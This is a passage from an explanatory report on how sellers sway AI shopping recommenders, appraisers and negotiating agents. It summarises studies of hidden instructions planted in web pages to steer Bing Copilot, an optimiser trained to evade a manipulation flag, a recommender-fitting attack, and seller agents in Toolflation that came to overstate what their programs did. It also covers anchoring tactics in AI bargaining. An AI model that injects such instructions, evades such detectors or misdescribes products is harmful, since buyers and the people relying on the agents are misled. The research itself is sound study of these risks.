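| Writer | Ranked by GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.41 | +0.65 | +0.13 | +0.87 | +0.72 |
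| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.20 | +0.72 | +0.45 | +0.77 | +1.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.26 | −0.26 | +0.23 | +0.59 | +1.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.27 | −0.05 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.40 | −0.49 | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.07 |

The largest gain is only about one place in a list of ten, and a weak writer made listings worse for every ranking model. Conventional marketing advice did no better. With GPT-4.1 as the writer, only four of the fifteen styles the researchers tried matched or beat the one-sentence instruction. Advertising copy lowered a listing by 1.8 places on average. A short story about the product, which they included because they expected it to fail, lowered it by 4.4.

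They then automated the search for a better instruction. In each round, they used the current instruction to rewrite the listings in 100 pairs of questions and listings, and four ranking models scored the results. Another model read the full history of scores and proposed a revision meant to raise the lowest of the four models' scores without reducing the highest. After 20 rounds, most instructions had improved, including when tested on GPT-5 and Claude, which were not used in the search. The fifteen starting instructions were very different, but their final versions gave similar advice: anticipate what buyers will ask for, use relevant keywords, make the text easy to scan and keep to the facts.

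The best of the fifteen gained about 0.3 places, averaged across the ranking models. When GPT-5 and Claude rewrote listings using only the one-sentence instruction, each gained almost 0.6 places, so a seller may do better by paying for a stronger model than by tuning a weaker model's instructions.

### What the questionable-content instruction caught

An optimiser rewarded for rank might learn to write manipulative descriptions, so Bagga and colleagues told the ranking models to mark these down and list any product whose text looked questionable. They tested this instruction by writing fourteen prompts for manipulative rewrites. Some rewrites were to include commands such as "rank #1" or hidden instructions to the model. Others were to invent reviews, awards or precise statistics, stuff the text with keywords or jargon, create false urgency, or imply that rival products disappoint.

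Across these attacks, the rewrites that the models flagged more often also tended to rank worse, partly because the models were instructed to rank lower whatever they judged manipulative. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the rewrites, while DeepSeek, Llama and Gemini flagged fewer.

In a second, harder test, the researchers explicitly told their optimiser to rank well while avoiding the flag, and started it from three manipulative prompts and one ordinary one. After six rounds, the flag rate had fallen by 60 percentage points on average and the rank score had risen by 2.2 places. The prompt for extreme superlatives began with all of its rewrites flagged and ended with fewer than 8% flagged under each of the five ranking models. With GPT-5 as the ranking model, it went from losing 4.14 places to gaining 0.52. Its wording had changed completely, and the prompts that started as manipulation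 ended up asking for a neutral, trustworthy tone and careful, factual prose. Bagga and colleagues conclude that under this instruction, and for these models, listings win through better content rather than manipulation.

The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. A ranking model that reads only the listing can detect boasting, but it can't check the flat's size. It may flag "A remarkable, world-class 70 square metres" but probably won't flag "Floor area: 70 m²", even if the flat has only 60. Three volunteers compared 100 rewrites with the original listings and rated their faithfulness at 91 out of 100 on average, but those rewrites came from one of the ordinary optimised prompts, not from the stealth attacks. An optimiser trained to avoid suspicion would learn to write in a sober tone whether or not its claims were true.

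### Fitting a model's criteria without lying to it

Even strictly true text can win for reasons unrelated to the buyer. *C3H* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, November 2026) presents an attack that adds no false words and never queries the system it targets. It exploits the fact that some recommenders compress a listing's text and photograph into a compact summary before comparing products. A feature has more influence if it survives the compression and if both the text and the photograph support it.

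The attack scores each feature, such as a balcony, with two formulas:

$$\hat\kappa=1-(1-C)(1-V),\qquad \hat\chi=A_{\text{text}}\times A_{\text{vis}}$$

Here $C$ measures how central the feature is to the text and $V$ how much attention a public image model gives it in the photograph. The first score is high if either $C$ or $V$ is high. With $C=0.5$ and $V=0.4$, it is $1-0.5\times0.6=0.7$. The second score is high only if both the text and the photograph support the feature. $A_{\text{text}}$ is 1 for a feature in the title but only 0.5 for one in the body, and $A_{\text{vis}}$ measures how well the photograph matches the word. The method ranks the features on each score and multiplies the ranks to choose which feature to promote. It then moves that feature's words to the front of the text, deletes filler and negative words, and makes small changes to the photograph's framing or light.

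On a recommender called VIP5, nine products that had appeared in almost no user's top 20 appeared there for 27% of 1,000 users after their listings were edited. Promoting a random feature from those that matched the picture achieved 17%, so most of the gain came from general tidying. The edited listings also gained exposure on a small Qwen model, and three content filters made almost no difference. The tests used small research systems and few products, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much such edits would sway a late-2026 shopping assistant.

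Guan and colleagues define the attack as shaping content to fit the model's criteria "rather than by deceiving the model". Deleting negative words does not fit that definition well. Removing "damp" from "renovated kitchen, damp bedroom" leaves only true words from the original listing, but it withholds the most useful word from the buyer.

Even if the seller deletes nothing important, whether rewriting a listing to fit the recommender's criteria serves the buyer depends on where those criteria come from. If a shopper asks for a backpack that holds a 15-inch laptop, moving the mention of the laptop compartment from the last line to the first helps the shopper and the seller, and hurts only sellers of worse backpacks. In C3H, the criteria come from the recommender's architecture instead. A balcony that photographs well and appears in the title beats a quiet bedroom, which is hard to photograph,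 even for a buyer who sleeps badly.

The *E-GEO* scores raise a similar doubt. The researchers chose the listing to rewrite at random from the ten, so it was no more likely than the others to be the right product. If rewriting only gave the ranking model better information, good matches should rise and poor matches should fall, and the average change in rank might stay near zero. A consistent average gain suggests that some of the new text's appeal doesn't depend on how well the product fits the request. Clearer listings could also rise because the model ranks vague ones lower, which would be reasonable. Comparing the gains of well-matched and badly matched products would help separate these explanations.

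### When every seller rewrites

Both experiments changed one listing and left the competitors' listings alone. In a market, competitors have the same tools and a reason to use them. In the logit example with eight otherwise identical products, a presentation term of 1 raised one seller's share from 12.5% to about 28%. If all eight sellers add it, the terms cancel and each seller returns to 12.5%, having paid for the rewriting. But a seller who refuses to join falls to 5%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller does better by rewriting whatever the others do, yet all of them end up worse off than if nobody had.

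Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, found the same structure in real search assistants. They created web pages for invented cameras and hid instructions to the AI in some of the pages. Without hidden instructions, Microsoft's Bing Copilot always recommended both of two comparable cameras. When one camera's page contained them, Copilot was 2.5 times as likely to recommend that camera as its rival, because the instructions made Copilot recommend the rival less often.

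The researchers then used four competing pages and varied how many attacked. An honest page was recommended more often if it attacked too, no matter how many rivals already did. Yet as attacks spread, recommendation rates fell for all the products. This can happen because an assistant may recommend several products or none, and Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks. An agent that must buy exactly one item can't reject every seller, so the buyer bears more of the harm.

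Repeated competition might restrain sellers who fear retaliation. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks* examines that possibility under its full title, *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025), and argues that capping the success rate of attacks may do little to reduce the incentive. A simple version shows how. Let an attack succeed with probability $p$ and bring a one-time gain of $G$, after which everyone attacks and the seller loses $L$ in every later period. If the seller values each period at $\delta$ times the one before, staying honest pays when

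$$pG\le pL\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

The success rate $p$ cancels because halving it halves both the temptation and the fear of retaliation. A cost for each attempt, or a reputation that a seller can lose, doesn't cancel.

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on competing AI writers. Its products are real programs, ten that fetch data from Amazon and ten that fetch data from Instagram. The researchers ran every program on every target beforehand, so they knew which could answer each of 360 questions per site. Each program had its own seller agent, which saw the program's actual output, all the rival descriptions and how often buyers had picked each program. The researchers instructed the agent, in a single sentence, to get selected more often. The sellers rewrote their descriptions before each of 19 rounds, and AI buyers chose from the descriptions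 alone.

All five seller models eventually wrote descriptions that overstated what the programs did. The table shows how often buyers chose the most capable program.

| Model writing for the sellers | Amazon | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original descriptions) | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
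| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

Losing the best program didn't always hurt the buyer. With the first four models, buyers mostly switched to other capable programs, and their success rate never ended more than seven points below its starting point. It often rose, because fuller descriptions helped them match programs to questions. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied the most popular descriptions until all the programs sounded alike. Buyers then chose the first program listed for 61% to 79% of the questions. Their success rate on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, compared with 28% for picking at random.

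In a shorter rerun, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their program returned largely restrained Gemini. The writers in ACES and *E-GEO* had similar instructions from the start, so their results apply to sellers who have chosen to be honest. The *Toolflation* market is harsher than a normal shop in other ways, since buyers saw no reviews, brands or past results. But it shows that deception can emerge from the loop without sellers planning it.

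### When the platform also gains

Platforms, like sellers, can learn from sales data. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* simulates a platform that sets the ranking, awards badges and may add decoys, alongside six sellers who choose how aggressively to optimise their text and how much to bid for prominence. Both sides learn by trial and error, without communicating, and repeat whatever has earned them the most. The paper calls the result collusion because their separate strategies end up exploiting the same buying agent.

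The measure of harm is consumer surplus, here the quality of the chosen product minus its price. It falls by 27.0% when only the platform learns and rises by 9.6% when only the sellers do. Adding these effects would give a loss of 17.4%, but the loss is 37.1% when both learn together. The platform sells the best positions to the highest bidders, and optimised text turns those positions into sales.

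The surprising gain from seller-only learning depends on the simulation's assumption that better sellers have higher margins and can afford more optimisation, which makes heavily optimised text a sign of quality. But an AI rewrite costs almost nothing, so a weak seller can buy as many as a good one. In *Toolflation*, where the list order was random and no platform sold positions, rewriting by sellers was enough on its own to ruin one market.

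The 37.1% loss also depends heavily on the assumed size of the agent's biases. The simulated shopper is a formula, not a language model, and its position effect is calibrated to ACES. Position bias alone produces a loss of 29.4%, about four-fifths of the total, while text bias alone produces a consumer gain of 10.3%. Across 82 checks with varied assumptions, the harm disappears only when the biases are removed, which supports the direction of the result more than its size. But ACES measured position effects for a user with no particular requirements, and position mattered far less when Tang, Zhang and colleagues gave models a detailed request. A formula calibrated to such requests would probably produce a much smaller loss.

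The baseline ranks products strictly by quality, so the agent's preference for the top of the page steers it towards good products. Part of the measured loss comes from removing that help. In the simulation, seller optimisation was harmless at bid weights up to two-thirds and harmful at a weight of one, where the platform ranks purely by bids. The simulation included no weights in between, so the harm could begin anywhere in that range.

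### When the model changes

A listing tuned to one model can lose its advantage when the buyer's software changes. Columbia Business School reports that upgrading to a newer version of Gemini reshuffled market shares in several product categories in ACES, although the listings stayed the same. It compares such an upgrade to a demand shock, a sudden change in what buyers want.

None of these experiments tested whether a rewritten listing keeps its advantage when a shopping service upgrades its model. In the *E-GEO* table, listings rewritten by Gemini rose one place on average when Llama ranked them but fell a quarter of a place when GPT-5 did. A service that switched from Llama to GPT-5 could therefore rank a rewritten listing lower than it would have ranked the original. Plain facts in a clear order should work more reliably across models, since the optimised instructions converged on them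 and also worked on models that weren't used in the optimisation. Chicago Booth notes that models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba responded almost identically to changes in Etsy listings.

Sellers who rely on a model's quirks have to restart the rewriting loop after every upgrade, and they may not know that one has happened. If a listing's sales halve overnight, the seller can't tell from the sales figures alone whether the model changed or a rival rewrote its listing better.

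## Photographs, list prices and opening offers in AI appraisal and negotiation

A rewritten listing can get an item onto an agent's shortlist without changing the agent's estimate of what the item is worth. In appraisal and bargaining, the seller wants to change that estimate. The owner of the two-room flat can try to raise it through the photographs, the list price and the first offer.

### How an automated appraisal works

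Human appraisers usually value a home by looking up similar homes that sold nearby, adjusting each price for the differences, and averaging the results. A simple automated version does the same with the weights from the hedonic equation:

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_i\,e^{\sum_k\beta_k(x_k-x_{ik})}$$

Here $P_i$ is the sale price of comparable home $i$, $x_k$ is an attribute of the home being valued, $x_{ik}$ is the same attribute of the comparable, and $\beta_k$ is its weight. Suppose a worn flat sold for $190,000, the two-room flat being valued is in good condition, and the difference in condition has a weight of 0.05. The comparable then implies that the two-room flat is worth $190{,}000\times e^{0.05}$, or about $199,700. *LLP* (2025) applies the same idea to second-hand goods by retrieving similar items and having a language model set a price from them.

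Property records give floor area but usually not condition. *Multimodal Machine Learning for Real Estate Appraisal* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) traces how appraisal models began using text and photographs alongside attributes and market data from about 2014, once deep learning could process them. Some models rate each photograph on a scale that people understand, such as luxury or condition. Others convert the photograph into a list of unlabeled numbers and learn which ones predict price. The ratings are easier to check but take more work to produce.

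*Vision-based Real Estate Price Estimation* (2017) was an early example of the first approach. It estimated luxury levels from photographs, drawing on 140,000 interior pictures from the design site Houzz, and beat Zillow's estimates on a set of about 9,000 homes. Pictures on a design site show furniture as well as rooms, so a luxury score learned from them probably measures both.

### What photographs add

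A home's appearance correlates with its price, but it adds much less explanatory power once a model includes the home's size and age. Glaeser, Kincaid and Naik (2018), in *Computer Vision and Real Estate*, studied Boston homes using Google Street View pictures. They first removed the effects of location and year of sale, then measured how much of the remaining variation in price each kind of information explained.

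| Information in the model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| City assessor's score for exterior condition | 3.2% |
| Street photographs | 11.7% |
| Basic attributes, such as size, age and rooms | 31.0% |
| Basic attributes and assessor's score | 31.3% |
| Basic attributes and street photographs | 32.8% |

The photographs outperformed the score from an assessor who had visited the home, but they raised the total by less than two percentage points. When the researchers trained the model on half the homes and tested it on the other half, adding photographs raised the figure only from 28.4% to 28.5%.

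The same study's best-known estimate is much larger, at about $68,000, or 17%, for a home whose looks scored one standard deviation higher. That score came from photos alone, and photos also show a home's size, so the $68,000 doesn't measure what an owner would gain by repainting.

For 2,754 of the homes, Glaeser and colleagues also had interior photographs from Zillow listings. Pictures of the living room, bedroom and kitchen raised the variation explained from 38% to 43.4%, compared with 41.2% for the assessor's interior score. The paper doesn't describe a split-sample test for these pictures, so the gain might shrink on new homes. The result still matters for staging because the owner's side supplies the interior photographs, whereas Google takes the street ones.

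Photographs improved predictions far more in a November 2026 model of Australian house sales. *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* (Hossain, Das and colleagues, 2026) used 52,917 sales and about 264,000 listing pictures. Adding the pictures to the basic attributes cut the average error by 55%, adding facts extracted from the seller's description cut it by 49%, and adding both cut it by 64%.

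Listing pictures show interiors, and newer image models extract more from them, which may explain much of the difference from Boston. Or the random split may have put flats from the same development in both the training and test sets, so that the pictures helped the model recognise the building. Either way, these results give a model developer a good commercial reason to include the seller's photographs.

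### Language models as appraisers

A person who asks a chatbot for a valuation bypasses the trained price model. In *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal*, Geerts, Reusens and colleagues (2025) tested language models' valuations using only text, on 1,000 homes from each of four markets. They gave the model each home's attributes and the attributes and prices of ten other homes, half chosen for being nearby and half for being similar. They then asked for an estimate and a range that should contain the true price 90% of the time. They compared the results with those of LightGBM, a conventional machine-learning model trained on the full dataset.

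| | King County, US | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average error** | | | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.6% | 31.7% | 18.4% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.1% | 34.4% | 18.3% | 40.2% |
| LightGBM | 13.8% | 26.3% | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| **Prices inside the "90%" range** | | | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.5% | 25.8% | 40.3% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.5% | 51.4% | 64.0% | 3.6% |
| LightGBM | 90.5% | 90.5% | 86.2% | 85.1% |

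Outside Beijing, the language models came fairly close to the specialist model with only ten examples. In King County, a prompt with a market report and ten nearby homes brought GPT-4o-mini's error down to 13.9%, matching LightGBM's. Their price ranges were much worse. GPT-4o-mini's ranges in King County averaged about $98,000 wide, less than a third of the width of LightGBM's, and nearly two-thirds of the true prices fell outside them.

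In Beijing, the errors clustered around 40%, which suggests a shared cause. Geerts and colleagues attribute them to the market's strong price trends. The ten example prices were probably out of date, and the models' estimates stayed close to them. Giving Llama a market report cut its average error to 33.2%.

These models are old by late 2026 standards, and a current one may be more accurate and better calibrated. But people already rely on such advice. *A man let ChatGPT sell his home* (Angelo, 2026) describes a Florida seller who used ChatGPT for most of the process and sold for $100,000 more than any agent's estimate. One sale can't show whether ChatGPT judged the market well or the seller was lucky.

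A staging effect of 5% matters across many homes even when the typical error is 18%, because ordinary errors go in both directions and partly cancel, whereas sellers stage only to push estimates up. The effect is hard for a single buyer to notice, especially when the model has given a narrow range.

### The condition score as a way in

Suppose a model reads a home's condition from its photographs and produces a score $q$:

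$$q=c+\lambda s$$

Here $c$ is the true condition, $s$ is the amount of staging and $\lambda$ is how strongly staging affects the score. If condition has a weight $\beta$ in the price equation, staging multiplies the appraisal by $e^{\beta\lambda s}$, which has no effect when $\lambda$ is zero. With $\beta=0.05$ for one step on the condition scale, furniture and lamps that raise the score by one step add about 5.1% to the appraisal, or about $10,250 on a $200,000 flat.

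Published systems suggest that $\lambda$ is often above zero, although none of them measures it. In *Using AI to Improve Price Transparency in Real Estate Valuation*, Xu (2025) had VLMs score property photographs for aesthetic appeal, condition and cohesiveness, and found that the scores made a price model more accurate. Some of what lowers these scores, such as peeling paint, stays with the property after a sale, but a living room's cohesiveness depends heavily on whether the sofa matches the curtains, and the seller may take both.

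In the model from Hossain and colleagues, presentation can affect the estimated price without an explicit score for it. The image features capture lighting, colour palette, style and the objects in view, and the price model gives weight to whatever correlates with higher prices. The seller's wording can affect the estimate in a similar way. A language model reads the description and records whether the home is "recently renovated" or has "luxury finishes", so the price model can treat a flattering phrase as an attribute of the home.

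Condition scores reflect real changes to a home. Glaeser and colleagues tested theirs on homes whose owners had obtained permits for major remodelling, and in their main matched comparison the value predicted from pictures rose by about $16,000.

Machine ratings also vary in quality. *Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment* (2026) asked open models to rate the buildings in 1,281 street pictures on a scale of 1 to 5 after considering paint, windows, structure and maintenance. Ratings from the best model, Llama 4 Scout, had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the average human rating, the same as a typical human rater's.

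A home's condition seems hard for AI to judge from listing photographs. In *From platforms to price*, Koch, Despotovic and colleagues (2025) sorted homes into three condition classes. Experts' labels clearly improved a price model, while a neural network classified only about 60% of homes correctly and improved the model less. Koch and colleagues cite the varied quality and style of listing pictures as an obstacle. Such a high error rate gives sellers plenty of opportunity to get their homes rated too highly.

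Sellers so far seem to do little retouching of kitchens and bathrooms, the rooms where condition matters most. According to Real Estate News (2026), a study of the major American property portals found digital alterations in about 6% of living room and bedroom photographs and in less than 1% of kitchen and bathroom photographs. Replacement skies accounted for 69% of all altered images. The study counted only digital alterations, so it leaves out physical staging such as rented furniture and good lamps. A replacement sky could still raise an estimate if the model has learned that homes with bright exteriors sell for more.

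### A necklace in four settings

No published experiment appears to have shown an AI appraiser the same home with and without staging and compared its dollar estimates. Cherep and colleagues restaged houses, but they asked models which one to recommend. A model can prefer the prettier of two houses and still value both at $400,000, so their win rates don't measure whether or how much staging raises an appraisal.

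In the closest direct test, *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, Lee (2026) bought a gold-tone chain necklace for $2.43 and photographed it worn with a blazer against a wood-panelled wall, worn at a party, worn with casual clothes in a recycling yard, and lying flat with nobody in the picture. In July 2026, Lee asked several models for its price, in about ten separate sessions for each model and picture. The table shows how many times higher the estimate was in the formal setting.

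| Model | Formal photo against flat photo | Formal photo against yard photo | Formal against yard, described in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.30 | 3.32 | 2.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | 1.96 | 1.33 | 3.86 |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.87 | 1.23* | 2.57 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.28 | 3.57 | 2.79 |

The ratio with an asterisk does not differ significantly from 1. Kimi K3's typical estimate rose from $45.50 for the flat photograph to $103.90 for the formal one. Smart clothes don't fully explain the models' estimates, since GPT-5.6 gave its highest figure, $128.50, for the party photograph, and Grok responded mostly to the presence of a person.

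Even the flat photograph produced estimates 8 to 19 times the purchase price. Lee rightly separates this baseline error from the effect of the setting. Most of those estimates were reasonable for a fashion necklace in a shop, and a photograph can't show that this one was bought cheaply on Temu.

Written descriptions of the clothes and setting had a similar effect, so cropping the wearer out of the picture might not help if the listing still mentions the gala. The descriptions also changed the wording about the earrings, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the clothes and setting. An instruction to ignore clothing and setting reduced Claude's formal-to-yard ratio from 3.32 to 2.58 and had no detectable effect on the other three models.

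The experiment shows that current models can change a price because of things that aren't part of the sale, but its ratios can't be applied to a flat. It used one necklace and one wearer, and the pictures differ in pose, lighting and background all at once. It is also hard to tell from a photograph what a chain is made of, so it isn't absurd to infer from a tailored blazer that the wearer bought better jewellery. A flat comes with a floor area, an address and nearby sales, which should limit how much a lamp can change the estimate.

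The effect weakened when Claude priced the formal and yard photographs in the same conversation. The ratio fell to 1.48, even though Claude never recognised the necklaces as the same object. Lee suggests that a model's first estimate may have anchored its second. In the staging experiments on people, by contrast, furniture seemed to matter more when participants could compare rooms.

### List prices as anchors

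The classic demonstration of anchoring in property is *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale. They had students and working estate agents tour a real house in Tucson, Arizona, and read a packet of information about it. The packets were the same except for the list price. Agents who saw a list price of $65,900 appraised the house at $67,811 on average, while those who saw $83,900 appraised it at $75,190. The strength of the anchor is the gap in the estimates divided by the gap in the anchors:

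$$\frac{75{,}190-67{,}811}{83{,}900-65{,}900}\approx0.41$$

An index of 0 would mean that the agents ignored the list price, and an index of 1 would mean that they copied it. The students' index was about 0.48, so professional experience helped only a little. The agents generally denied giving the list price much weight.

Giving the asking price some weight would have been reasonable, since an owner knows things about a house that a visitor doesn't. An automated appraiser can learn from data to do the same. The Zestimate, for example, uses the asking price when a home is on the market. If most sellers ask for roughly what they will get, relying on the asking price makes a model more accurate on average, but it also lets an owner who asks for far too much raise the estimate.

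Most anchoring experiments on language models use numbers unrelated to property. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, inserted anchors in two ways. One was to ask whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure, and then ask for the quantity itself. The other was to put an irrelevant statement before the question, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114." For most models, they asked each of 100 questions about 100 times per condition.

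The index for the higher-or-lower questions was the same as above, but with medians instead of averages. It averaged 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with a usual range of 0.4 to 0.6 in experiments on people. The share of questions of both kinds that showed a clear effect was 61% for the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B, 27% for GPT-4o, 25% for DeepSeek-R1 and 22% for Qwen3-235B in its thinking mode. The two reasoning models did best, but their lead over GPT-4o was much smaller than GPT-4o's lead over the smallest models.

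The irrelevant numbers had less effect on the large models, influencing GPT-4o on only 13% of those questions. A list price is more like the first kind of anchor, because it concerns the quantity the appraiser has to estimate. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) separates reasonable from unreasonable influence by presenting the same number as either informative or irrelevant and subtracting one index from the other:

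$$S=AI_{\text{informative}}-AI_{\text{irrelevant}}$$

When a model has a high $S$, its answer depends on where a number comes from. The answer can still be inaccurate, because the test's informative anchors are 1.5 times too high or too low. An appraiser that relies on list prices and ignores numbers from slot machines would score well on $S$ but overvalue every overpriced flat.

When Huang and colleagues told two small models to be careful, the share of anchored questions rose slightly in both. Making the model set out its own standard before answering reduced the share from 35% to 25% for Llama 3.1 8B but had no effect on Qwen2.5 7B.

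### Where the anchor acts inside a model

Researchers can trace an anchor's influence by running a model with and without it, then copying internal activity from one run into the other. If copying the activity at a certain point moves the answer back toward what it was without the anchor, that point carries some of the influence. Huang and colleagues did this with ten questions on Llama 3.1 8B and found the effect mainly in the early layers, where the model is still combining pieces of text into meanings. They see this as one reason longer reasoning helps, because later text can weaken a shallow early influence.

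A larger study from June 2026, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, complicates the earlier findings. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman turned 100 estimation questions into multiple choice, with the correct answer and both anchors among nine options. They compared prompts containing a slot-machine number with prompts that had a string of X's in its place, and measured how much the number reduced the correct answer's lead over the anchor.

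The anchors' influence ran through connections between components more than through individual components. It was concentrated in the earlier layers of the Llama models, as in the first study, but in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models. Within each model, high and low anchors acted through almost the same pathways. Training a model to follow instructions left the influence in roughly the same layers but changed which connections mattered most.

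An engineer who weakened the pathway for high list prices would probably weaken the one for low prices too. The engineer would have to repeat the work for another model family, and perhaps after each round of training. Both predictions are guesses based on experiments that used a slot machine and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six even smaller models. High anchors mostly shifted probability toward higher answers, but a formal measure of how much the anchor contributed didn't always agree with the shift. A tool that reports which part of a listing influenced an estimate could therefore miss an effect that a simple before-and-after test would catch.

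Owusu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models resisted anchors when confident and yielded to them when unsure, whether or not their original answers were right. An unusual flat with few comparable sales may therefore be the easiest to overprice.

### Opening offers between agents

In a negotiation, an anchor comes from an opponent who can defend it. For *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), Takenami, Huang and colleagues at Kyoto University had AI sellers and buyers bargain over 161 items from Craigslist listings, with each side given its own target price. In some runs, the researchers told the seller to open above its target, without saying by how much. In others, they also warned the buyer about the tactic.

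They scored the seller's result from 0, at an assumed lowest acceptable price, to 1, at its target price.

| Model on both sides | No instruction | Seller told to anchor | Buyer also warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The scale covers 70% of the gap between the two sides' targets, so GPT-4o's gain of 0.37 is about 26% of that gap. Llama 3's gain was about 44% of it. Warned buyers did better than unwarned ones but still paid more than buyers whose seller had no such instruction.

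In one example with GPT-4o, the seller of an apartment wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. Without the instruction, the seller opened at $2,550 and they settled at $2,150. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and they settled at $2,450. The opening offer rose by $200 but the final price rose by $300, because the seller conceded $300 instead of $400. The instruction may therefore have made the seller tougher throughout, in which case the higher opening offer explains only part of the increase in the final price.

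In 32 of 50 negotiations that Takenami and colleagues examined closely, the GPT-4o buyer reported more satisfaction when the seller had anchored, despite the higher price. They suggest that a large concession from a high opening offer looks like a success. An agent that overpaid may therefore tell a user who asks that it got a good deal.

They then replaced the buyer with a reasoning model and kept the same seller. Anchoring lowered the Qwen2.5 buyer's result by 0.41 on an equivalent scale, but lowered the result of QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, by only 0.26. With a warning about the tactic, QwQ lost nothing on average. Without a warning, OpenAI's o1 lost 0.40, about as much as GPT-4o's 0.38. With one, o1 lost 0.20 and GPT-4o lost 0.32. So the paper's conclusion that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring holds for QwQ, but holds for o1 only with a warning. In one warned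 negotiation over the apartment, o1 paid $1,950 and GPT-4o paid $2,400.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the opening offer. In a simulated camera market, the seller opened at either $550 or $520, and the higher opening generally led to higher final prices with GPT and Gemini models. Prices were lower still when the buyer made the first offer, so a buyer's agent can use the tactic too.

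Many agents would concede too much or demand too much early in a negotiation. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models and people bargained over a deal in which both sides could accept any price between $225,000 and $235,000. When the parties could exchange only numbers, every AI buyer opened at exactly $225,000, while two of the AI sellers gave away their lowest acceptable price early. People opened nearer the middle and reliably settled around $230,000.

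Opening and final terms can be strongly correlated even without anchoring. In the supply-contract negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the quantity a buyer first proposed correlated at 0.91 with the final quantity. But some buyers needed more than others, and their first offers reflected this. Among buyers of the same type, the correlation fell to between 0.31 and 0.35. Similarly, homes with high list prices may sell for more because they are worth more rather than because of anchoring.

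*TERMS-Bench* (2026) randomly varies how harsh the other side's first offer is compared with its true limit, so the offer reveals little about what that side will accept. A researcher could add staged and unstaged photographs to the same design to test whether an agent concedes more when the photographs show the flat furnished.

### A staged flat with a high list price

Until someone runs that experiment, a small model can show how the two tactics might combine. Let $V$ be the value that an agent would give the flat from its photographs and attributes, and $L$ the list price. The agent's appraisal is

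$$E=(1-a)V+aL$$

where $a$ is the anchoring index. It then bargains, starting from its appraisal, while the seller starts from the list price. They settle at

$$P=(1-s)E+sL$$

where $s$ is the share of the distance that the buyer gives up. Take $a=0.3$, close to DeepSeek-R1's index on general questions, and $s=0.5$, an even split. The list price then has a total weight of $a+s-as=0.65$, because it counts once in the appraisal and again in the bargaining.

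Suppose the flat is worth $200,000 and staging raises $V$ by one condition step, to $210,250.

| Flat and list price | Appraisal | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, listed at $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Staged, listed at $200,000 | $207,200 | $203,600 |
| Empty, listed at $240,000 | $212,000 | $226,000 |
| Staged, listed at $240,000 | $219,200 | $229,600 |
| Staged, listed at $252,300 | $222,900 | $237,600 |

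Staging adds about $3,600 whether the list price is fixed at $200,000 or $240,000, so the effects of staging and list price are additive. They compound only if staging lets the owner ask for more. In the last row, the owner keeps the list price 20% above what the flat appears to be worth, and staging adds about $11,600.

The example's assumptions favor the seller. A real buyer can walk away or buy another flat, and an agent with a firm budget of $205,000 could not pay most of these prices. An agent that refused to pay more than it had estimated before seeing the list price would stop at $210,250, leaving only the effect of the staging to correct. The second row also assumes that the buyer bids up to its appraisal when the owner asks for less, which no sensible agent would do.

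If a sale closes at $237,600, the price goes into the public record as a comparable. Averaged with four uninflated sales of similar flats at $200,000, it raises the next owner's appraisal by about $7,500, even if that owner stages nothing. Machine appraisals can in turn affect what people pay. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) compared similar homes that Zillow's algorithm had overvalued or undervalued, and the overvalued ones sold for 2.22% more. That estimate depends on the algorithm having no information about the homes that the researchers lacked. If it holds, one staged sale can slightly raise the prices of neighbouring flats.

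## Image changes that people cannot see

A buyer looking at the photographs of the two-room flat can see the sofa and the lamps and decide to ignore them. The buyer cannot do this with an adversarial perturbation, because it can change what the agent detects in a photograph without changing what the buyer sees.

### Why tiny changes can mislead a model

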